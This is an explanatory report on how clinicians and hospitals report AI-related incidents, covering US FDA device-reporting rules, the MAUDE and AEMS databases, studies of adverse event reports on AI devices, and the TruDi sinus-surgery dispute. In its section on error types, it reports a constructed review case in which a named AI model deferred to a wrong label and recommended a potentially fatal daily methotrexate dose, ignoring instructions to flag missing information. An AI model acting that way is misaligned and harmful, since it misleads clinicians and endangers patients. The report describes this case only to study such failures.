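# Frontline incident reporting for AI in hospitals and clinics

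## What is an AI incident in a hospital, and who can report it?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, flag patients who may be getting worse, write up visits and answer clinicians' questions. These tools sometimes contribute to errors. An AI incident is an event in which an AI tool's output or behaviour harmed a patient, or could have, whether or not the tool malfunctioned. A frontline report is an account of such an event from someone who uses the tool or sees its effect in care, most often a nurse, physician, pharmacist or technician.

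Nobody knows how common AI incidents are. ECRI, a US-based patient safety nonprofit, points out that no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. It surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, so the sample is small and leans towards people who oversee care. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had come across a wrong output, and people who cannot tell whether a tool erred are unlikely to report it.

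### The tools and who sees their output

Most AI tools that legally count as medical devices analyse medical images. They take a scan, such as a head CT, and mark a suspected finding or move the scan up the radiologist's queue. By March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,400 AI devices, most of them in radiology, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The radiologist sees the mark on the image, but the physician who ordered the scan usually sees only the radiologist's written report.

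Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations. Risk scores are one example. A model running in the background of the electronic health record uses vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses to estimate a patient's chance of a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse or physician when the score crosses a threshold. A missed case is harder for staff to notice than a false alarm that interrupts them, because the model produces no alert.

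An ambient scribe listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. Everyone who later opens the chart relies on the signed note, and few of them were in the room. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* summarises a study which found that 62.6% of US hospitals using records software from Epic, a leading supplier, had adopted ambient AI by June 2025. A related tool drafts replies to the messages patients send through a hospital's online portal. A nurse or physician edits the draft, and the patient who reads the final version may not know that software wrote the first one.

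Chatbots for clinicians answer typed questions about a drug, a guideline or a particular case, and usually only the person who asked sees the answer. The hospital may have no record of the exchange if it never approved the chatbot.

AI is also built into equipment in operating theatres and at the bedside. ECRI has evaluated AI-enabled products for anaesthesia, fall prevention and colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, software can outline a suspected polyp on the live video. The people in the room may see that outline for a few seconds, and it may not be recorded in the chart.

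Much of the AI that clinicians now encounter produces text, although radiology dominates counts of authorised devices. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,342 physicians answered a question about the AI they use in practice. Of these, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits or billing, 19% to draft portal messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

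*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) observes that patients and families have traditionally been early detectors of harm, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. A daughter can see that her father has the wrong pill, but not that his risk score stayed low when it should have risen. Staff are therefore left to notice most AI failures.

### What can go wrong, and what to call it

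Most of the terms used for errors in patient safety also apply to AI. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient safety website, defines an adverse event as harm that comes from medical care rather than from the underlying disease. For example, an AI image reader would be one cause of an adverse event if it left a small brain haemorrhage unmarked, the radiologist trusted it and called the scan normal, and the patient suffered damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

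A near miss is an error that someone caught, or that stopped by chance, before it reached or harmed the patient. Safety bodies define the term slightly differently. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a definition from the US Military Health System, limits it to events that never reached the patient and classes those that reached the patient without causing harm as no-harm events. PSNet uses the term more broadly, and gives the example of a nurse who hands pills to the wrong patient in a shared room, where the patient recognises the mistake and does not take them. The broader usage suits AI tools because their errors often enter a patient's chart without physically affecting the patient.

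Suppose a woman with diabetes tells her physician that she takes 14 units of insulin at night, but the ambient scribe writes "40 units" in the draft note. The physician notices the error and corrects it before signing. If the wrong figure had gone into the record, the next doctor to admit her might have ordered nearly three times her usual dose, which could have lowered her blood sugar dangerously. This is a near miss, and it leaves almost no trace once the physician has corrected the note.

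A hazard exists before anything has happened to a particular patient. AHRQ, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines a hazard as a setting or technology that has the potential to cause harm. Joyce and colleagues describe a hazard in sepsis and risk models trained on historically skewed data. These models may underestimate the risk for non-white patients, who then get fewer alerts and slower attention.

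In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling. For example, a bedside monitor that stops sending alarms after a software update has malfunctioned.

The remaining term, "alignment-relevant failure", comes from AI safety research. It means a failure in which the AI pursues something other than what its users intend, such as pleasing the user or optimising a proxy, rather than making a random slip. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for reviewing clinical AI failures and illustrates it with constructed cases, one of which may be such a failure. In that case, a new patient asks for a refill of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients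 take weekly because daily doses can be fatal. Her outside records list 10 mg with no schedule, and her pill bottle reads 10 mg daily. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended refilling the daily dose with routine monitoring, although its instructions were to name any missing information on which a recommendation depended.

Mui and colleagues attribute this to deference to an erroneous outside source and failure to recognise a well-known hazard. A model that follows whatever the bottle's label says or the patient requests will probably do the same with other drugs, whereas one that missed the weekly dosing rule for methotrexate may have a much narrower problem. One output isn't enough to tell which fault caused the error. The insulin error is easier to classify because "fourteen" and "forty" sound alike, and the scribe most likely misrecognised the word.

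### Incidents without a malfunction

Under Health.mil's definition, a safety event can be caused by equipment failure but does not have to be. Similarly, under the federal device rules, a device may have "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury through its design, its labelling or a user's error, as well as by malfunctioning.

A risk score can contribute to harm while performing exactly as labelled. Suppose the label states that the score catches 80 of every 100 sepsis cases, so the 20 it misses are within specification. A nurse might take the absence of an alert as a sign that one of those 20 patients is well, and check on them less often. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Joyce and colleagues consider it a particular risk with language models, which sound authoritative even when their answers are uncertain. They also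 warn that having a trained person review the output does not guarantee protection, because the reviewer is subject to the same bias.

An output can mislead without containing a false statement. In another of Mui and colleagues' cases, the model recommends amoxicillin "at standard dosing" for a 17-kg boy with an ear infection. Children's doses depend on weight, and the appropriate amount for him was about 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day. A hurried clinician who had to decide what "standard" meant could prescribe well above or below that.

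It is debatable whether the scribe malfunctioned in the insulin case. If the vendor warns in its terms that drafts may contain errors and that the clinician must check them, it can argue that the scribe performed as intended. The physician should not have to resolve that argument before filing a report, and a form that opens with a question about whether the device malfunctioned would discourage reports of cases like this. Mui and colleagues would instead have reviewers trace the whole path from the information that went into the tool to how the user read the output and acted on it, without assuming that either the software or the clinician is wholly at fault.

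### What a report adds to automatic monitoring

Hospitals can also check AI tools without relying on complaints. Performance monitoring collects a tool's outputs over weeks or months, compares them with patient outcomes where possible, and flags shifts in averages, such as a fall in accuracy. It can detect missed cases that no one on the ward noticed, and it can compare groups of patients, which a single nurse cannot do. It is much less useful for individual cases, because, as Mui and colleagues note, it rarely shows why a specific failure occurred or what to change.

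Suppose the scribe in the insulin case drafts 10,000 notes a month and writes "40" instead of "14" in five of them. That is 0.05% of the notes, too few to noticeably change any average. If the hospital measures quality by how heavily clinicians edit the drafts, the physician's correction wouldn't stand out either. Correcting the dose changes only two characters, fewer than fixing a clumsy sentence, so the draft would score as nearly perfect.

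A two-line report from the physician would be more useful here. The physician could give the number spoken, the number written and the drug, and mention catching the error only by knowing the patient's usual dose. A reader could then guess that the scribe might also confuse "thirteen" with "thirty" or "fifteen" with "fifty", and test it on those pairs.

The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page says that reports alone cannot show how often a problem occurs, partly because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often the devices are used. Five reports of misheard insulin doses, for example, could come from five hundred notes or five million.

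Reports also depend on someone linking the event to the AI tool that contributed to it. Mui and colleagues expect near misses to reach review mainly when a clinician recognises that AI was involved. If so, staff will report an AI scribe with its name on the screen more often than an equally faulty model working unseen in the health record.

### Where staff can report

The nearest place to report an AI incident is the hospital's own incident system, which takes reports of all kinds of patient safety events. Duke Health, in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its form, so that a reviewer with AI expertise joins the investigation.

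Clinicians and hospitals can also work with a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects and analyses safety reports. Participation is voluntary, and the government has no part in the work that the organisation and provider do together, according to ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021) for healthcare risk managers. The reports are privileged and confidential, and can be disclosed only in limited situations, under the rules set out in *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product* from HHS, the US health department. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Organizations Program* page explains that this legal protection is meant to remove the fear of lawsuits and professional sanctions.

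ECRI co-runs one of these organisations. Separately, it has run a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it explicitly opened the network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). On its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* page, ECRI promises to tell people who report problems what it learns.

The FDA receives mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily through MedWatch, and the FDA's *Reporting By Health Professionals* page invites reports of use errors as well as serious adverse events and quality problems. Device reports have long gone into a public database, MAUDE. Its replacement, AEMS, launched on 11 March 2026, according to the trade guide *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026).

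| Channel | Who may report | What it covers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident system | Hospital staff | Harm, near misses and unsafe conditions, with or without a device | The hospital's safety reviewers; at Duke Health, also AI reviewers and the staff responsible for the tool |
| Patient Safety Organization | Clinicians, group practices and facilities that work with one | Safety events wherever licensed professionals deliver care | The organisation and the provider, under confidentiality |
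| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Clinicians, other providers and health systems | Suspected AI errors and unsafe AI behaviour, including errors caught in time | The reporter; the manufacturer, if ECRI finds a hazard; a wider audience, if ECRI issues an alert |
| Vendor | Users of the tool, or the hospital employee responsible for it | Whatever the feedback button or the contract allows for, such as wrong or strange outputs | The vendor; the hospital, if the two have arranged it |
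| FDA | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals (some reports compulsory); clinicians, patients and caregivers (voluntary) | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions and use errors involving products the FDA regulates | FDA staff, and the public through the database |

The physician in the insulin case could use any of the first four, provided the practice works with a Patient Safety Organization. The FDA may not be the right place to report the case because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, many documentation tools fall outside its authority.

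Where the physician reports the error also affects who can learn from it. A report to the hospital may lead to a warning for colleagues. The vendor can correct the scribe for every customer, but has no general duty to tell them what went wrong. ECRI can warn other hospitals, but only if the physician takes the time to write to an outside body about a mistake that hurt nobody. With another patient waiting, the physician may well press a thumbs-down button, if the scribe has one, or just correct the number and sign the note.

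## Which AI failures must be reported to the FDA?

Federal device rules do not require individual nurses or physicians to report AI failures to the FDA. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to medical devices from hip implants to software, places reporting duties on manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". These facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery, diagnostic and treatment centres. The duties cover AI only if it counts as a medical device. Distributors only have to keep records.

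### Who has to report what

A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to it. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. Hospitals have ten work days to report in either case. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page, they do not have to report malfunctions, but they may do so voluntarily.

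A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment or damage. Many delays in diagnosis don't meet this definition. If a patient waits an extra day for antibiotics because a sepsis score stayed low, and then recovers fully without being in danger, the hospital probably doesn't have to report the delay.

The ten days begin when the hospital "becomes aware" of the event. Under the rule, that happens as soon as any of its medical personnel has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. If a nurse has reason to suspect that a sepsis tool's failure to alert staff contributed to a death, the ten-day period begins even if the nurse tells nobody.

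The hospital need not report if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse or risk manager, to conclude that the device played no part. This exception matters for AI because a clinician usually reviews the output before it affects the patient's care. A reviewer might blame a missed haemorrhage on the radiologist alone. That would be a mistake if the radiologist had relied on the software, because a device can contribute to harm through user error. The hospital makes this decision itself, but it must keep its reasoning on file, where the FDA may inspect it.

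Manufacturers have a wider duty and must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 calendar days. The deadline is five work days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has requested such reports in writing. The information can come from any source, and the manufacturer must investigate each event, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the current online text of the regulation. The manufacturer must also assess every complaint about a device's safety or performance, including spoken ones. A radiologist who phones the vendor about a missed haemorrhage can therefore trigger a mandatory report without contacting the FDA. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory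 staff.

Importers have a similar duty to report deaths and serious injuries, but eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* directs them to report malfunctions only to the manufacturer.

| Who knows about the event | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it recurred | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases |
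| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |
| Physician's office | No duty | No duty | No duty | None |

The FDA can relax these requirements for particular companies, for example by letting them send periodic summaries instead of individual reports. The agency said in 2019 that it had ended this practice, but a BMJ study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) found that the agency had continued it through unpublished exemptions. Some summaries wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

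The exemption for physicians' offices, in the last row of the table, covers a large part of medicine. "Physician's office" includes group practices as well as the offices of dentists, optometrists and nurse practitioners. If a diagnostic tool contributes to a death in a family practice, the practice has no duty to report it, whereas a hospital using the same tool would have ten work days to do so. The rule also exempts practitioners who make a device solely for their own patients, which could include a physician who builds a small AI tool.

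Clinicians in any setting can report voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting programme, online or by phone. The voluntary form is Form 3500; hospitals and companies use Form 3500A for compulsory reports. The FDA removes the names of voluntary reporters before it releases a report, and filing a report is not an admission that the device or the staff caused the event.

### When a wrong output counts as a malfunction

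If nobody died or suffered a serious injury, a report is required only if the device malfunctioned and the malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A bedside monitor that stops sounding alarms meets both conditions, because even if a nurse happened to be in the room the first time, the next patient might be alone.

AI that misses a finding is harder to judge. Suppose a head CT tool is labelled as detecting 90% of brain haemorrhages. A single miss doesn't prove that it malfunctioned. The second condition is also debatable. A missed haemorrhage can injure a patient, but the manufacturer might argue that serious injury is unlikely because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. It is not even clear what would count as a recurrence. An engineer can usually identify the fault in a silent alarm, but a model's next miss may involve a different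 kind of haemorrhage and have a different cause.

Now suppose that detection falls to 75% after the hospital buys a new scanner. The tool is performing well below its specifications and has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. If the hospital sees 40 haemorrhages a year, the expected number of misses rises from four to ten. But those ten misses are spread across several radiologists, and each miss looks like one that the label allows for. The manufacturer could detect the change by analysing trends, but only if it knew which patients turned out to have haemorrhages, and Part 803 does not require hospitals to supply that information.

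Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the FDA's idea of a malfunction does not suit some problems with AI models. A model may perform poorly on patients unlike those in its training data, or get worse as the patient population changes. It may give very different results for similar patients, or do badly for one racial group despite good overall accuracy. Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting system was developed for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

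This criticism is convincing for failures that show up only across many patients and for errors that someone caught in time. It is weaker when a patient has died or been seriously injured, because the rule then requires only that the device may have been a factor, not that it malfunctioned. A hospital would have to report a death that followed a missed haemorrhage even if the tool had performed as labelled, provided someone recognised that the tool might have contributed.

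### AI that is not a medical device

These reporting rules do not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software from that definition. FDA webinar slides list them as administrative support for a health care facility, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale. The requirements after sale include incident reporting, so vendors of excluded software have no duty to report.

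Decision support has to meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. Two other law firm briefings, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), discuss them. In simplified form, the software must be intended to:

1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors;
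2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline;
3. support a health professional's decision or make recommendations to that professional;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

AI that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Software for patients or caregivers can also be a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page confirms that the agency's existing device policies still apply to it. Sepsis scores are harder to classify. A tool that shows a nurse only a number would fail the fourth criterion, because the nurse cannot review the basis for it. A tool that also lists the laboratory results and diagnoses behind the score is more likely to be excluded from the device definition, unless it analyses a continuous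 signal from a monitor. Two sepsis tools that make the same mistake could therefore be subject to different reporting requirements, depending on whether they show the basis for their scores.

The FDA's guidance on how it interprets the criteria is not legally binding. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and issued the current one on 29 January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the new guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement of device requirements for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The four statutory criteria have not changed, so such software may still legally be a device. But if the leniency extends to the reporting requirements in Part 803, a vendor that hears about a dangerous recommendation could choose not to report it, with little risk of penalty.

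The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger also note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

Most ambient scribes probably fall outside the device rules as well, because their vendors can describe drafting a note as administrative support or record-keeping. If a scribe also suggests a diagnosis or a change of dose, that function looks like decision support and would have to meet the four criteria to be exempt. General-purpose chatbots are even less likely to count as devices, because the definition of a device depends on intended use. If the vendor does not offer a chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, it probably does not become a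 device when a physician asks it about a drug.

The boundary may move again. *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of the FDA's device centre, lists an August discussion paper on regulating devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It also lists a September notice about exempting radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, the review that most such tools go through before sale. Such an exemption would leave the reporting duties in place, and the FDA would rely on them more.

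### Why nobody has to report the insulin error

The AI scribe that wrote "40 units" for an insulin dose of 14 only turned speech into a note, so it is probably not a medical device. If it isn't, the FDA's device reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803) does not apply.

If the AI tool were a device, a physician's office would have no duty to report the failure. A hospital clinic would have to report only after a death or serious injury, and this patient was unharmed.

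That leaves the vendor as the only party that might have to report the error. An insulin overdose of that size could be life-threatening, so there is a good argument that the error would be likely to cause serious injury if it recurred. The vendor could dispute that the scribe malfunctioned and argue that most physicians would notice the wrong number. But the vendor would first have to learn of the error, and the physician has no obligation to mention it.

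The answer is the same even if the physician misses the error. Suppose the wrong dose enters the chart, a hospital doctor orders 40 units, and the patient needs intensive care. This is clearly a serious injury, but if the scribe is not a device, Part 803 does not require the hospital or the vendor to report the scribe's role in it. The physician could still report it to MedWatch, although the FDA may have no authority over the product.

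### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and has published them in its MAUDE database since 1999. In March 2026 the agency launched AEMS to replace MAUDE and six other databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run. According to the FDA press release, AEMS first replaced the databases for drugs and cosmetics, vaccines, animal drugs and animal food. It was due to replace MAUDE and the databases for human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

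The FDA does not appear to have confirmed that the device reports moved from MAUDE to AEMS on time. In late July, its *MDR Data Files* page still said that MAUDE data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. On 18 August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) described MAUDE as updated monthly. Between the end of May and 24 September, the device centre's news page did not announce that the move was complete. A search for reports about an AI device should therefore cover both systems.

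AEMS should make such searches easier. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that MAUDE covers only the past ten years and returns at most 500 records per search. In its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to offer device reports going back to 1986 and tools for charting them. The firm also says that the new system does not change the duty to submit reports, although the FDA has dropped some of the codes that companies use in electronic reports.

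The other main change in AEMS is real-time publication of reports. For drugs this replaces quarterly publication, but MAUDE already adds device reports every month, so the gain for devices is smaller. Suppose a nurse learns on 1 June 2026 that an AI device may have contributed to a serious injury. If the hospital uses its full ten work days, it writes to the manufacturer on 15 June. If the manufacturer then uses its full 30 days, the report reaches the FDA on 15 July, and MAUDE's monthly update makes it public in August. Real-time publication would make the report public a few weeks sooner, but it would still take about six weeks to reach the FDA.

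## What do the FDA's adverse event reports show about AI devices?

MAUDE holds few reports about AI devices. Researchers and journalists who searched it in recent years found between a few hundred and about 1,400, out of the millions the FDA has received. Most of the reports concern a few products, and many describe faults that have little to do with AI. Around 95% of authorised AI devices have no report that researchers could link to them.

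Some other devices generate far more reports. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* counts 6,930 reports about a single type of heart catheter between December 2023 and April 2026. Part of the difference is probably that catheter injuries are easier to notice. If a catheter injures the heart, the team in the room often finds out the same day, whereas an abnormality that software missed may be noticed only weeks later.

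### A few products account for most reports

Babic and colleagues checked 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 adverse event reports about them from the same period. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory instrument from bioMérieux that identifies bacteria and other microbes (319 reports). The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose meter, which people with diabetes use with a phone app (275 reports). Neither is similar to the devices that read medical images, which make up most of the FDA's list.

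Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of AI device reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. Their table does not support the 98% figure. It groups the reports by product code, the FDA's three-letter label for a type of device. The four largest codes account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so four devices could not account for more than that. The reports are still heavily concentrated, but the contrast with other devices is doubtful.

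A large number of reports does not mean that a device is unusually dangerous. Most of the reports about the microbe instrument describe misidentified organisms, often because of gaps in its reference library. Many of the glucose meter reports attribute the problem to user error, as when a man used expired test strips. Babic and colleagues suggest that these two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates has only two reports, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again.

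### Did the AI contribute?

Of the 943 reports, 857 (91%) are labeled "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". Both deaths were of people who used the glucose meter, and both reports describe the death as unrelated to it. In one, a woman told the company that her husband had died, and later information showed that the meter had played no part. In the other, the user had many health problems and no evidence linked the meter to the death.

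The injury label can be hard to interpret too. In January 2019, HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, gave a negative result for a patient who later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a mistake by one of its analysts, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider the injury label inaccurate. Their view is debatable, because the hospital received a wrong result from an AI product, and whether a person or a model caused the error made no difference to the patient.

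Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices to judge whether AI had played a part. They concluded that it potentially had in 108 (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little detail to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

An older analysis covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite it as evidence that AI devices can be involved in real harm, because 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. The original researchers attributed 82% of the reports to problems in capturing data, 11% to the device's own processing, mostly algorithm errors, and 7% to the way people used the device. Most of the data-capture problems were mechanical. Of the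 266 reports, 184 were about one mammography machine, and many of those described moving arms, broken parts or scans that stopped halfway.

Ten of the 18 reports about use problems described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 about device problems. In five cases, people recorded their heartbeat at home during a heart attack and the device showed a normal rhythm. At least one of them delayed seeking help. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to use error. Underreporting may explain part of the difference in harm, because someone who misuses a device without consequences has little reason to report it.

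Both analyses are now out of date. By June 2026, the FDA's AI list had 1,614 entries, 60% of them from 2023 or later (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list. Only 115 (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share probably understates AI's role, because a nurse or patient may describe a missed heart rhythm without using any of those words.

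Manufacturers may also dispute reported events. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alerts, missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed or to user confusion, but declined to explain each case fully. Readers of MAUDE cannot check this because the database does not include the recordings.

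Few reports blame the AI as directly as one about Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound. It alleges that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures" and matches them to the wrong body parts. It mentions no patient harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, says the report does not indicate a safety issue.

### Missing details

Many reports lack basic facts that would help an investigator. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. This is a general weakness of MAUDE, where 90% of all device reports also lack the location. AI reports were more likely than device reports overall to lack the date of the event (32% versus 22%) and the reporter's occupation (30% versus 13%).

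The database also has a field for whether the reporter was a health professional. Babic and colleagues say that 73% of AI reports lacked this information, although their counts come to 65%. Either figure is well above the 43% for all devices. For most AI reports, then, the public record does not show whether a clinician, a patient or someone else first noticed the problem.

Location matters because an AI tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If a tool did badly with one model of scanner, ten reports could reveal the pattern, but the misses would look unrelated unless the reports named the site and the scanner.

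The software version matters for a similar reason. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had gone through version updates. If a report gives only the product's name, nobody can tell whether an update caused the fault or has already fixed it.

Manufacturers are supposed to fill such gaps, but they need the person who complained to cooperate. In one report, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, the manufacturer described several unanswered attempts to contact the user.

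### Why the totals differ

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found only 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. That is about half of Babic and colleagues' total, even though Lin's team searched MAUDE almost a year after Babic's study period ended. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a longer list of devices and recorded which had reports, but did not publish a total.

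| Source | AI devices checked | Period of reports | Reports found | Devices with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 2010 to 2023 | 943 | Not stated |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Up to November 2024 | 489 | 36 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Up to August 2024 | Not stated | 52 |
| Reuters | 1,357 | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 | Dozens |

The results differ partly because researchers match reports to devices in different ways. Lin and colleagues used the number that the FDA assigns to each authorisation. This avoids confusing similar products but misses reports that omit the number, and few of the 266 reports in the older analysis included it. Ren and colleagues instead searched for manufacturer and device names, which finds reports without a number but can also pick up an earlier version of the product that had no AI.

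The choice of devices can matter even more. The FDA compiles its AI list mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and says the list is incomplete. Leaving out the microbe instrument alone would cut Babic and colleagues' total by a third. The researchers who analysed the 266 reports excluded one device because they could not confirm that it used machine learning. A search for that device had returned 11,848 results, which would have far outnumbered the rest of their findings if they had included it.

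About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems with AI built in, such as CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners, according to Alshahrani. If a scanner's table jams, the report still counts as one about an AI device. So none of these totals is a count of AI errors, and a rise from one study to the next does not show that AI has become more dangerous.

### The TruDi sinus surgery system

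TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. The system had been on the market for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

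According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more had strokes after damage to a major artery.

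Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims in the suit that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order prevented its reporters from seeing the supporting material. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries.

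The counts cannot settle the dispute because MAUDE does not record how many operations took place. Reports rose from just under three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event, and a lawsuit may prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have.

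Even if the risk per operation did rise, the AI might not be the cause. TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument, which also depends on the tracking equipment and how accurately the system lines up the scan with the patient's head. An investigator would need to know which software version was running in each operation, whether the surgeon was using the AI feature, and where the instrument actually was.

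Most of the injury reports allege the same specific error, so they are more informative than Integra suggests. The company argues that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The recurring error and a ninefold rise in reports are together a good reason to investigate. The companies that sold and serviced TruDi are better placed than the public to find out how often surgeons used it and when each hospital received the new software.

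### Recalls without reports

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product that violates FDA rules. It is often a software fix, and the product may stay in use. Recalls are a partial check on MAUDE because they show that a company found a problem, whether or not anyone reported an event.

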